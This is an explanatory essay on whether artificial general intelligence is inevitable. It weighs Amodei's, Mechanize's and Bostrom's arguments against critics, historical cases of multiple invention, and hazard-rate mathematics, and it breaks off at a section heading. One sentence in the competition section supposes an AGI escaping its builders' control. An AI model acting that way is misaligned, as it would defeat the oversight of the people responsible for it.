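# Whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable

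## What the claim says and the argument for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people in the AI industry believe that somebody will build such a system whatever governments, companies or voters decide. A person who believes this will worry about who builds AGI and how, but will see little use in asking whether anyone should. Critics answer that people build technologies deliberately and can decide not to.

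Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the fullest recent statement of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI is so simple to create that it almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computation. In his view, if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. He does not see how anyone could persuade those states to stop, with so much money and military power at stake and no real means of enforcement. He also wrote that AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when humans first controlled fire.

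On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, because the benefits are great and because he thinks it possible to build AI safely. These reasons mostly support "undesirable", and his case for "infeasible" still rests mainly on the January essay. His position had also shifted somewhat, since in January he saw a path only to "a slight moderation" of the pace, but in November he proposed legislation to slow the leading developers down. He still denies that anyone can stop the technology, which is compatible with slowing it.

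Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, put the thought more briefly in 2019, when he told the New York Times that "Technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in the Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Taken literally, Altman's sentence means that people will make whatever they can make. Amodei also relies on competition, reward and a lack of enforcement, which gives a critic more to examine. Lovely describes a more extreme version of the claim from a movement named effective accelerationism, whose adherents derive AGI's inevitability from the second law of thermodynamics.

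### What counts as AGI

On some definitions AGI already exists, which would settle the dispute about whether it is inevitable. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), the science journalist George Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how able it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that generality was enough and that AGI had therefore arrived, since language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

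Other definitions are stricter. OpenAI's 2018 charter, cited in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of test batteries that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet this standard, because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and a serious weakness in long-term memory disqualifies a system however strong its other abilities are. Whether current systems qualify as AGI is still disputed, and there is little agreement on how to settle the question. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims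 of AGI* (2026), neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, specified a definition or a test when they declared in September 2026 that AGI was here.

Amodei writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every tool that a person working remotely would have. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical reply to the January essay, accepts the term as a fine alternative to "AGI" for most purposes. Powerful AI is harder to achieve than AGI, so anyone who shows that it is inevitable has also shown that AGI is, but not the reverse. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, is harder still, and several opponents of the inevitability claim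 have superintelligence in mind when they talk of a ban.

### Five meanings of "inevitable"

The word runs together at least five claims, which need different evidence:

1. Possibility: the laws of nature allow AGI.
2. Imminence: AGI is likely to arrive within a few years.
3. Certainty: somebody will build AGI at some time, whatever else happens.
4. Conditional inevitability: somebody will build AGI at some time, provided that civilisation and technical research continue.
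5. Unpreventability: nobody who exists today, alone or together with others, can keep it from happening.

People combine these claims in different ways. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, though he told an interviewer in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. Someone could agree that AGI is imminent and still think a determined government could halt the work. Mowshowitz puts the chance of powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%, which doesn't commit him to any view on whether it will arrive in the next thousand years.

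Much of the disagreement comes from shifting between "soon" and "eventually". Borretti (2026) objects in *On Inevitability* that "inevitable" covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. He proposes "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years, so that a speaker has to say whether AGI is 5-inevitable or 500-inevitable. Lovely concedes in the Guardian that if humans last for many millennia, nobody can know that they won't eventually build AGI. But the message he hears from the industry is that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile. Both writers have identified a real fallacy. The claim that someone will build AGI eventually does not imply that anyone should build it now, or that nobody can delay it.

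Three imaginary histories help to pull the five claims apart.

| Claim | People first build AGI after 10,000 years | People build AGI once, then ban it | People could build AGI and never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | True | True | True |
| Imminence | Counts against it | Depends on the date | Counts against it |
| Certainty | Fits | Fits | False |
| Conditional inevitability | Fits | Fits | False, if civilisation and research last |
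| Unpreventability | Depends on the reason for the delay | Fits, for the first AGI only | Depends on who did the preventing |

Conditional inevitability is compatible with a delay of ten thousand years, although nearly everyone who wants to stop AGI would call such a delay a complete success. It is also compatible with a ban imposed after AGI has been built, because it only concerns the first AGI. The conclusion that humanity must learn to live with AGI for good requires a further claim, that nobody could get rid of it.

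Only the last history refutes conditional inevitability, and nobody could ever observe it in full, because at any given date people would know only that AGI had not come yet. They can, however, observe restraint, a decision not to develop or deploy a technology despite strong incentives to do so. Restraint with no end date amounts to indefinite postponement, which may or may not last forever.

Unconditional certainty is too strong to defend, since a large enough catastrophe would prevent AGI. The version worth testing is conditional inevitability, the claim that people will build AGI unless technical research in general stops. If a worldwide halt to AI research alone met that condition, the claim would mean only that people will build AGI unless they stop trying. With the broader condition, a civilisation that continued physics, medicine and engineering for as long as it lasted, but never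 built AGI, would be a counterexample.

The claim that AGI cannot be prevented is also ambiguous about who would be preventing it. Each AI company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, but this doesn't settle whether all the companies together, or the governments with authority over them, could stop development. Amodei recognizes this, so his argument moves on from rival companies to authoritarian states.

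### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and making one takes chips, computation, algorithms and data. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, developers feed it huge amounts of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later predictions are slightly better. Specialised chips in data centres do the arithmetic. The total number of operations (FLOP) is the training compute, which is roughly the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the seconds they run. For illustration, 100,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days would supply about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In post-training, developers then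 shape the model with example answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success at set tasks. According to Borretti, the field emphasised larger pre-training from 2020 to 2023, reasoning models arrived around 2024, and reinforcement learning has taken the lead since then. Running the finished model takes more computation, called inference compute.

The link between these ingredients and ability is empirical. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, counts over a decade of evidence for these laws, though he has also said that the trend is not certain to continue. Better methods also reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is known as algorithmic progress. AGI could therefore come within reach through cheaper chips, better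 algorithms or both. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, so restricting them is a different problem from restricting algorithms, which are ideas.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the reasoning behind conditional inevitability runs as follows:

Premise 1: It is possible to build AGI.

Premise 2: Building it keeps getting cheaper.

Premise 3: There will always be actors able and willing to build it.

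Premise 4: No barrier will hold forever.

Conclusion: Somebody will build AGI, unless civilisation or technical research ends first.

Amodei's point about the simple recipe supports the first two premises, his point about rival companies and states supports the third, and the lack of enforcement supports the fourth. The argument is closely related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities unless technological development effectively ceases. Falling cost strengthens the argument mainly through the other premises. A government can watch every organisation able to afford a project if there are only a few, but if there are thousands, some are likely to be reckless or hidden, and a barrier has to stop them all.

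The argument as it stands has gaps. A cost can fall every year and still level off above what anybody will pay. The same actor must also be both able and willing to build the technology, and that can take a while. According to the Guardian essay, the world had enough computing power to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, more than a decade before OpenAI did so, but people did not know that it was worth doing. This example shows only that development can be delayed.

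The gap in premise 4 is more serious. Even if every barrier eventually fails, there may never be a time without one, because people may put up a new barrier before the old one fails. For example, a chip embargo might last thirty years, and a treaty might take effect in the twenty-fifth. To reach the conclusion, the defender needs the stronger premise that an able and willing actor will eventually face no barriers for long enough to build AGI.

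Opponents dispute different premises. The computer scientist Erik Larson rejects premise 1. According to Campanella (2024), Larson calls it a myth that human-level AI is achievable, let alone inevitable, because human intelligence does not reduce to calculation and problem solving, and because people understand their own minds too poorly to reproduce them. Only the first reason would rule out AGI permanently. People could come to understand their minds better, and developers already train models without a theory of the mind.

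None of these critics argues directly against premise 2. Borretti comes closest when he says that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, but advancing the frontier can get more expensive while reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper.

He mainly disputes premises 3 and 4. He is writing chiefly about superintelligence, and he counts effectively two frontier companies, both in one city, and only two countries in the race. The company count is arguably too low, since Google also builds frontier models, but the group is still small. He adds that China can see a common danger as well as America can, and that rich societies already regulate valuable and much less dangerous things almost out of existence. Lovely disputes the same two premises. He argues that governments do not maximise profit, so the reward that attracts companies may not attract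 states, and that advanced models depend on supercomputers whose chips come from a highly monopolistic industry. He also suspects that talk of inevitability spares people from having to defend AGI on its merits. He may be right about their motives, but that does not affect whether the four premises are true.

Dave Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. The word "willing" in premise 3 therefore describes something that law can change.

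The remaining critics dispute premise 4. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes hard global limits, which he thinks would need less international cooperation than people suppose. His limits would hold AI's general capability to approximately human level, so under looser definitions of AGI they would allow AGI and block only more capable systems. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The bill shows that some legislators want a barrier, but premise 4 is about whether any barrier would last and whether another would be ready to replace it when it failed.

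## Whether technologies arrive whatever people choose

People often conclude that AGI is inevitable because they believe that a useful invention will come once it is possible, and that nobody's decision makes much difference. This belief is a form of technological determinism, a term that covers two theses. The first is that technology shapes society, so that people's tools largely determine how they live and govern themselves. The second is that technology develops along a path that people do not choose. Only the second bears on whether AGI will come. Someone can believe that the plough transformed every society that used it and still think that people decide which machines to build.

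### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The most careful version of the thesis about development is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

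The EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version of the conjecture, which covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow. A possible machine that was never built because nobody had a use for it would refute this version but not the qualified original. Bostrom also presents the conjecture as a bolder form of the expectation that people will in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities if development continues on a broad front. That more cautious expectation allows AGI to be an exception.

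Bostrom argues that a neglected capability does not stay hard to reach. Even if nobody funds research on it, work in other fields may produce it indirectly, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The way people pour the sand determines where the piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills.

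He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability could be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people could be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on AGI in a civilisation that otherwise kept doing science would make the conjecture false in the second way.

If AGI is possible and counts as an important basic capability, Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that it will be developed unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture gives no date. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions change how soon a capability arrives, and he considers his view compatible with the idea that the Industrial Revolution might never have happened if history were rerun. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

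The conjecture also allows that development might cease, but Bostrom means all of science and technology, so stopping AI research alone would not be enough. The conjecture therefore implies that AGI would arrive even under a worldwide ban on AI research. Bostrom's reasoning does not fully support this conclusion. It explains why people eventually obtain a technology they have neglected, since somebody will develop it once doing so takes very little effort, but a ban aims to prevent even that small effort. General progress would make a ban harder to enforce, because ever smaller projects could succeed, but enforcement might improve as well. The analogy with sand does not show which would improve faster.

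### The Mechanize argument

Mechanize is a company that wants to automate the entire economy, and its founders defend a much stronger thesis than Bostrom's. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, regardless of what it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their subject is AI that can replace human workers in virtually every job. Such a system would be at least an AGI, so the argument covers AGI if it works at all. It has five premises:

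1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, which fixes much of the order in which technologies can appear.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies without contact arrive at similar techniques when they face similar problems.
4. Societies can forgo a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantages are slow to arrive.
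5. AI that replaces human labour has no good substitute, and it would bring large advantages quickly.

That technologies depend on earlier ones is hard to dispute, but it proves little about whether they are inevitable. Nobody could have invented the telescope before learning to grind lenses, but it does not follow that people who could grind lenses had to invent it. The argument's other premises have to show that a technology must follow once its prerequisites exist.

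### Multiple discovery

Barnett and colleagues support the second premise with famous cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Sociologists call such cases multiples and have long collected them. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any single inventor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railroad, which looks inevitable given railroads and electric motors. He suggests that if history were replayed from the start, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar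 order.

In a 1961 work quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), and that those made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again.

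Long lists of multiples cannot show how common they are, because nobody has compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure the rate. Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 implies that a rival finished first on roughly 2.5% of research projects. Hill and Stein found more than one team at work on 2.9% of the protein structures in a database that covers nearly the whole field of structural biology. At the US patent office, formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications. Clancy estimates that if a researcher abandons an ordinary idea, and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2–3% each year, it will probably still be unpublished after twenty years.

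Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and found a second, independent attempt at 105 of them, counting workable descriptions and serious failures. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. He tried to exclude copying, so he did not count Thomas Hancock, who worked from a sample of Charles Goodyear's vulcanised rubber, as a second inventor of it. Potter admits that many of these decisions were judgement calls. The legal scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, and Potter's figures are well below that. But they may understate how replaceable inventors are, since people stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it.

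Clancy attributes the gap between ordinary and important ideas to attention, because many researchers look for a discovery when they can see in advance that it will matter. He therefore thinks the main trunk of science and technology is robust but its branches and twigs are not, and that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. AGI clearly belongs to the trunk, since its importance is obvious in advance and several companies are trying to build it. It is unlikely to fail to arrive because one laboratory closed or one gifted researcher chose another career.

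Cases where several people independently made the same discovery show that society did not need any particular inventor. They do not show that a society which forbade the work would have got the result anyway, because removing one inventor leaves the others free to continue, while a ban is meant to stop all of them. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He also thought that distant scientists make the same discoveries because much the same social and intellectual forces act on all of them. Those forces include law and funding, so two inventors in different countries who know nothing of each other may still both depend on their work being permitted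 and rewarded.

Language models illustrate how much a technology's arrival depends on people's attention. Barnett and colleagues calculate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Lovely describes a much longer delay before GPT-2, when nobody knew that such a project was worth attempting. By 2020 companies knew, and they acted almost as soon as they could. The short gap before GPT-4 is evidence of how quickly well-funded organisations develop a technology when they want it and nothing stands in their way.

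### Inventions that nobody made

Another limitation of all these lists is that they contain only inventions that somebody made. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports a later exercise by Potter, who used the AI model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have. The aeroplane, for instance, was not possible until there was an engine powerful enough for its weight. The blog concludes that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible. Strictly, the exercise shows this only for technologies that did arrive, because a technology that was possible in 1850 but that nobody has thought of since could not appear in the sample.

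Drago (2025) makes this point with Roman concrete in *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal of the Mechanize essay. If the Romans had never invented their concrete, he writes, nobody would know that modern concrete was missing anything.

Historians can partly get around this problem by comparing communities that lost contact, since each can reveal what the other missed. Clancy describes two such separations. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely stopped citing each other, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of their papers grew less alike every year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on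 such problems. So a large and talented community can miss something valuable for decades. Clancy cautions that the most important results may have crossed the divide anyway, or both sides may have found them.

The objection seriously weakens the general thesis, but it weakens the case for AGI less. People miss inventions that they have not imagined or do not value. They have already imagined AGI, and they value it. If AGI never arrives, it will be because it is impossible or too expensive, or because people deliberately prevented it.

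### Societies without contact

Barnett and colleagues support their third premise with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated agriculture, street grids, currency, bureaucracies that collected taxes, and professional armies. People also invented writing independently several times, on clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark paper. Barnett and colleagues compare this to biological evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses separately developed eyes that work like cameras. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies will find whatever their culture.

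The essay also lists the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but Drago replies that this example counts against the essay's argument. People in Mesoamerica knew the wheel and put wheels on children's toys. The Maya built a straight causeway more than sixty miles long but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago finds the explanation inadequate, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

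The Mesoamericans had the capability to make wheels and did not use it, which refutes the idea that every society adopts an efficient technique as soon as it can. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's conjecture, which is about obtaining capabilities rather than using them. A defender can also reply that Mexico uses wheels today. Drago anticipates this reply and objects that a thesis with no time limit can never be proved wrong. He is right about that, but wheels came to Mexico through conquest by a society that used them.

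### Selection by competition

Competition between states could make technological development hard to control even if every society chooses freely. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed this mechanism in 2015 and called it military–economic adaptationism. Suppose that several states choose different technologies for their own reasons, and some of those technologies make a state richer or stronger in war. States that adopt them expand, and their neighbours either copy them or risk defeat. Eventually all the surviving states use the advantageous technologies, including states whose people never wanted them. This can happen without anyone intending it and without a law of history.

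Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one company over ten years will see people making decisions that could have gone differently, while one who studies many rival states over several centuries may see the same technologies prevail nearly everywhere.

The mechanism should weaken wherever competition weakens. Bostrom, in a shorter text also titled *The Future of Humanity*, writes that in the past, if a country adopted policies that stopped growth, other countries kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He contrasts this with a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which would have no outside competitor. Some of Drago's evidence also fits this pattern, although he presents it as evidence against determinism. He notes that large parts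 of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states with complex bureaucracies, and he attributes this to a lack of the competition that produces them.

The pressure to build AGI therefore depends on political relations, which can change. A world government would remove it, and so might an agreement between rivals if each could check that the others were keeping it. The mechanism also favours only technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them. If the major states came to believe that an AGI would escape its builders' control, competition would give them less reason to build one. Selection operates on technologies that at least one state already has, so it explains the spread of a new weapon much better than it explains why somebody makes the first one, except where states build a weapon because they expect their rivals to.

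Barnett and colleagues rely on competition for their fourth premise. They concede that countries restrained nuclear power, but attribute this to the availability of coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts to control the printing press, British industrial machinery and American encryption software. But in each case the technology already existed, and the authorities were trying to stop its use or spread. These cases are therefore good evidence that AGI would be hard to contain once it was built, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't prevent it from being built.

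They say human cloning seems to be a real counterexample, but argue that it has been feasible for only about one generation and that any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear.

Drago objects that the essay's claim narrows from technologies in general to those that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any technology that people have forgone that it cannot have been decisive. The charge is partly fair. The thesis could be tested, because one can judge whether a technology offers its advantages quickly without knowing whether people developed it. But the test would require classifying technologies before looking at what happened to them, and Barnett and colleagues classify cloning afterwards.

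He also disputes the claim that AGI has no substitute. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it became a cheap alternative to fossil fuels. Drago thinks people could do the same for AI that assists workers and for narrow systems that are superhuman in a single field, though he admits that he cannot guarantee success. But the Mechanize essay points out that a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. For Drago's proposal to work, the substitutes would have to do nearly everything AGI could do, at a similar cost, because any large gap would give somebody a reason to build AGI. Good substitutes would still reduce the reward for building it, which would make a prohibition easier to sustain.

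### Choices and where they lead

Lovely argues in the Guardian that technologies are products of deliberate human choices, and that people can change the forces that motivate those choices. Drago makes the same point about AI. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer.

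People choose to make technologies, but that does not by itself refute inevitability. Every driver in a rush-hour traffic jam chose to be on the road, yet the jam was predictable because thousands of people had similar reasons to travel at the same time. Likewise, if enough organisations have strong reasons to build AGI, any one organisation's choice makes little difference to whether it is built. Lovely's argument is stronger where it concerns the forces behind these choices. Governments can change what companies gain from building AGI, just as a city can reduce traffic jams by charging drivers to enter. Drago's examples count against the Mechanize thesis's claim that technologies must come in roughly the same order. They are weaker evidence against inevitability, because an event that people can bring forward by decades may still be bound to happen.

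He finds it odd that a company that believes automation is inevitable is recruiting engineers, since an inevitable event would happen without them. This objection is weak. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and someone who wants automation sooner has a reason to work on it even if it will come anyway.

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, takes a position between the two sides. Keller accepts that technology shapes society, for instance that cultures which farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those which farmed with hoes, and mostly grants that a technology with strong incentives behind it will eventually prevail. But Keller responds to the comparison of technology to a stream by pointing out that much of the world's water is not at the lowest point. It is in lakes and glaciers, sometimes miles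 above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live without much of modern technology despite the incentives to adopt it.

The Amish are a limited precedent because they live inside a powerful state that protects them from conquest, and Keller grants that less efficient societies were conquered in feudal times. Humanity as a whole would not need such protection, but every state able to build AGI would have to refrain from building it. Keller also argues that even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

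## How the odds add up over long periods

Even if people might hold AGI back for a long time, they may not be able to do so forever. Laws lapse, governments fall and inspectors make mistakes, so there may be some chance every year that somebody gets past the barriers and builds AGI. These small chances add up over the years, even if there is never a time without a barrier. If they add up to certainty, that would fill the gap in premise 4, but whether they do depends on how the yearly chance changes over time.

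### When "eventually" means "certainly"

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance that somebody builds AGI in year t if nobody has built it before. The chance of getting through that year without AGI is 1 − h(t), and the chance of getting through a series of years is the product of these figures. The probability that somebody ever builds AGI is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …

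with one factor for every year, without end.

Suppose that each year, if AGI doesn't yet exist, it has a 1% chance of arriving. The chance of a century without AGI is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of AGI within the century is about 63%. Within 500 years it is over 99%, and it approaches 100% as the period gets longer.

The result can be very different if the hazard shrinks. Whether P equals 1 then depends on the sum of all the yearly hazards. If the sum is infinite, P equals 1, because 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h). The chance of avoiding AGI is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum, which falls to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite and no single year has a hazard of 1, P stays below 1. After some year, the remaining hazards must add up to less than one half. A civilisation has a nonzero chance of reaching that year without AGI, and if it does,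 it has a better than even chance of never building it.

| Yearly hazard | AGI within 100 years | Within 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 1% a year | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 2% a year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 5% a year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | 7% | 100% |

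If the hazard starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% a year, each year's hazard is 98% of the one before, so the second year's is 0.98% and the third year's is about 0.96%. Over all time, these hazards add up to 0.5, which gives about a 39% probability that AGI ever arrives. AGI would probably never arrive, even though it could arrive in any year.

In the last row of the table, the hazard falls towards zero, but AGI is still certain eventually because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly, however, that the probability of AGI would be only about 13% after a million years and would not reach 50% for roughly 10³⁰ years. A claim can therefore be true over unlimited time but have no practical consequences.

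### The same argument about nuclear war

The argument has a long history in the debate over nuclear war. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". The cryptographer Martin Hellman made the case at more length in *Nuclear War*, where he compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who pulls the trigger once a day on a 600-chambered revolver with one bullet has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. He may live for several years, but the extra chambers only delay his death. Hellman concluded that freezing or even halving the nuclear arsenals would not prevent an eventual war, and that people would have to abandon the whole mentality of war.

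Hellman later put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at roughly 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of such a war over a century would be between 26% and 95%. Over unlimited time, every figure in the range would make war certain, so the long-run argument can seem secure even when nobody knows the yearly risk well.

People can also easily exaggerate what a yearly risk implies. Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years* quotes the physicist David Gross, who puts the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year and tells people that their chances of living another fifty years are "very small". At a constant 2% a year, the chance of fifty years without nuclear war is 36%.

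*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) calculates the eventual probability of war from a starting yearly risk and the rate at which that risk falls. If the risk falls by the same percentage every year, the eventual probability stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the risk doesn't fall, or if the percentage reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability goes to 1. For example, suppose a 1% risk falls by 2% in the first year, and each later percentage cut is 5% smaller than the last. War eventually becomes certain because the risk levels off at about 0.67% a year instead of falling to zero.

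Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated a more hopeful case, quoted in The Strategist. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and people cut it by a fifth each year, the total for all time is 5%. If they halved it each year instead, the total would be only about 2%. The yearly risk would never reach zero, which the article says supporters of abolition like to point out.

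The Strategist objects to the comparison with tossing coins because one year's events change the next year's odds. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. This objection undermines the assumption that h stays constant, but the formula still holds, since h(t) is defined as the chance in year t given that the event has not yet happened, whatever else has happened. Similarly, if a government narrowly failed to build AGI in secret, the others might be frightened into much stricter controls, or they might decide that the existing controls were useless and hurry to build AGI themselves.

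A single reform that halves the yearly hazard of AGI and leaves it there only delays AGI. People would have to keep reducing the hazard to leave a lasting chance that AGI never comes.

### Many actors and one barrier

Adding organisations raises the odds of AGI in much the same way as adding years. Suppose that 20 organisations each have a 5% chance of building AGI in the next decade, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 40 organisations it is 87%. This is why people who believe AGI is inevitable emphasise the spread of the technology.

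Now suppose that all 20 depend on the same thing, such as a type of chip whose sale a group of governments controls. There is a 95% chance that the controls hold for the whole decade and no organisation succeeds, and a 5% chance that they collapse and all 20 succeed. Each organisation still has a 5% chance, so studying them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the previous one. But the probability that at least one of them builds AGI is now also 5%, and it would still be 5% if there were a thousand of them.

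Most real barriers would be somewhere in between, because some actors could evade them even while they held. If the controls have a 5% chance of collapsing, and each of the 20 organisations also has a 0.5% chance of evading them while they hold, the total chance of failure is about 14%. A barrier is much less effective if it binds only some of the actors. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some nations might proceed with superintelligence even if most agreed to stop, so it calls for strict monitoring and enforcement.

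Having many actors can be dangerous even if none of them is greedy or hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of agents who all care only about the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because one agent who overestimates the benefits is enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Real developers' judgements are not independent, since they read much the same research and hire from the same small pool of people, so treating them as 20 separate chances overstates the problem. A shared rule would still help, because it would replace many separate decisions with one.

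The risk that a shared barrier will collapse also accumulates over time. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing in each decade, the chance that it collapses within 20 decades is again 64%. Its collapse would also remove the constraint on every actor at once.

### If something else happens first

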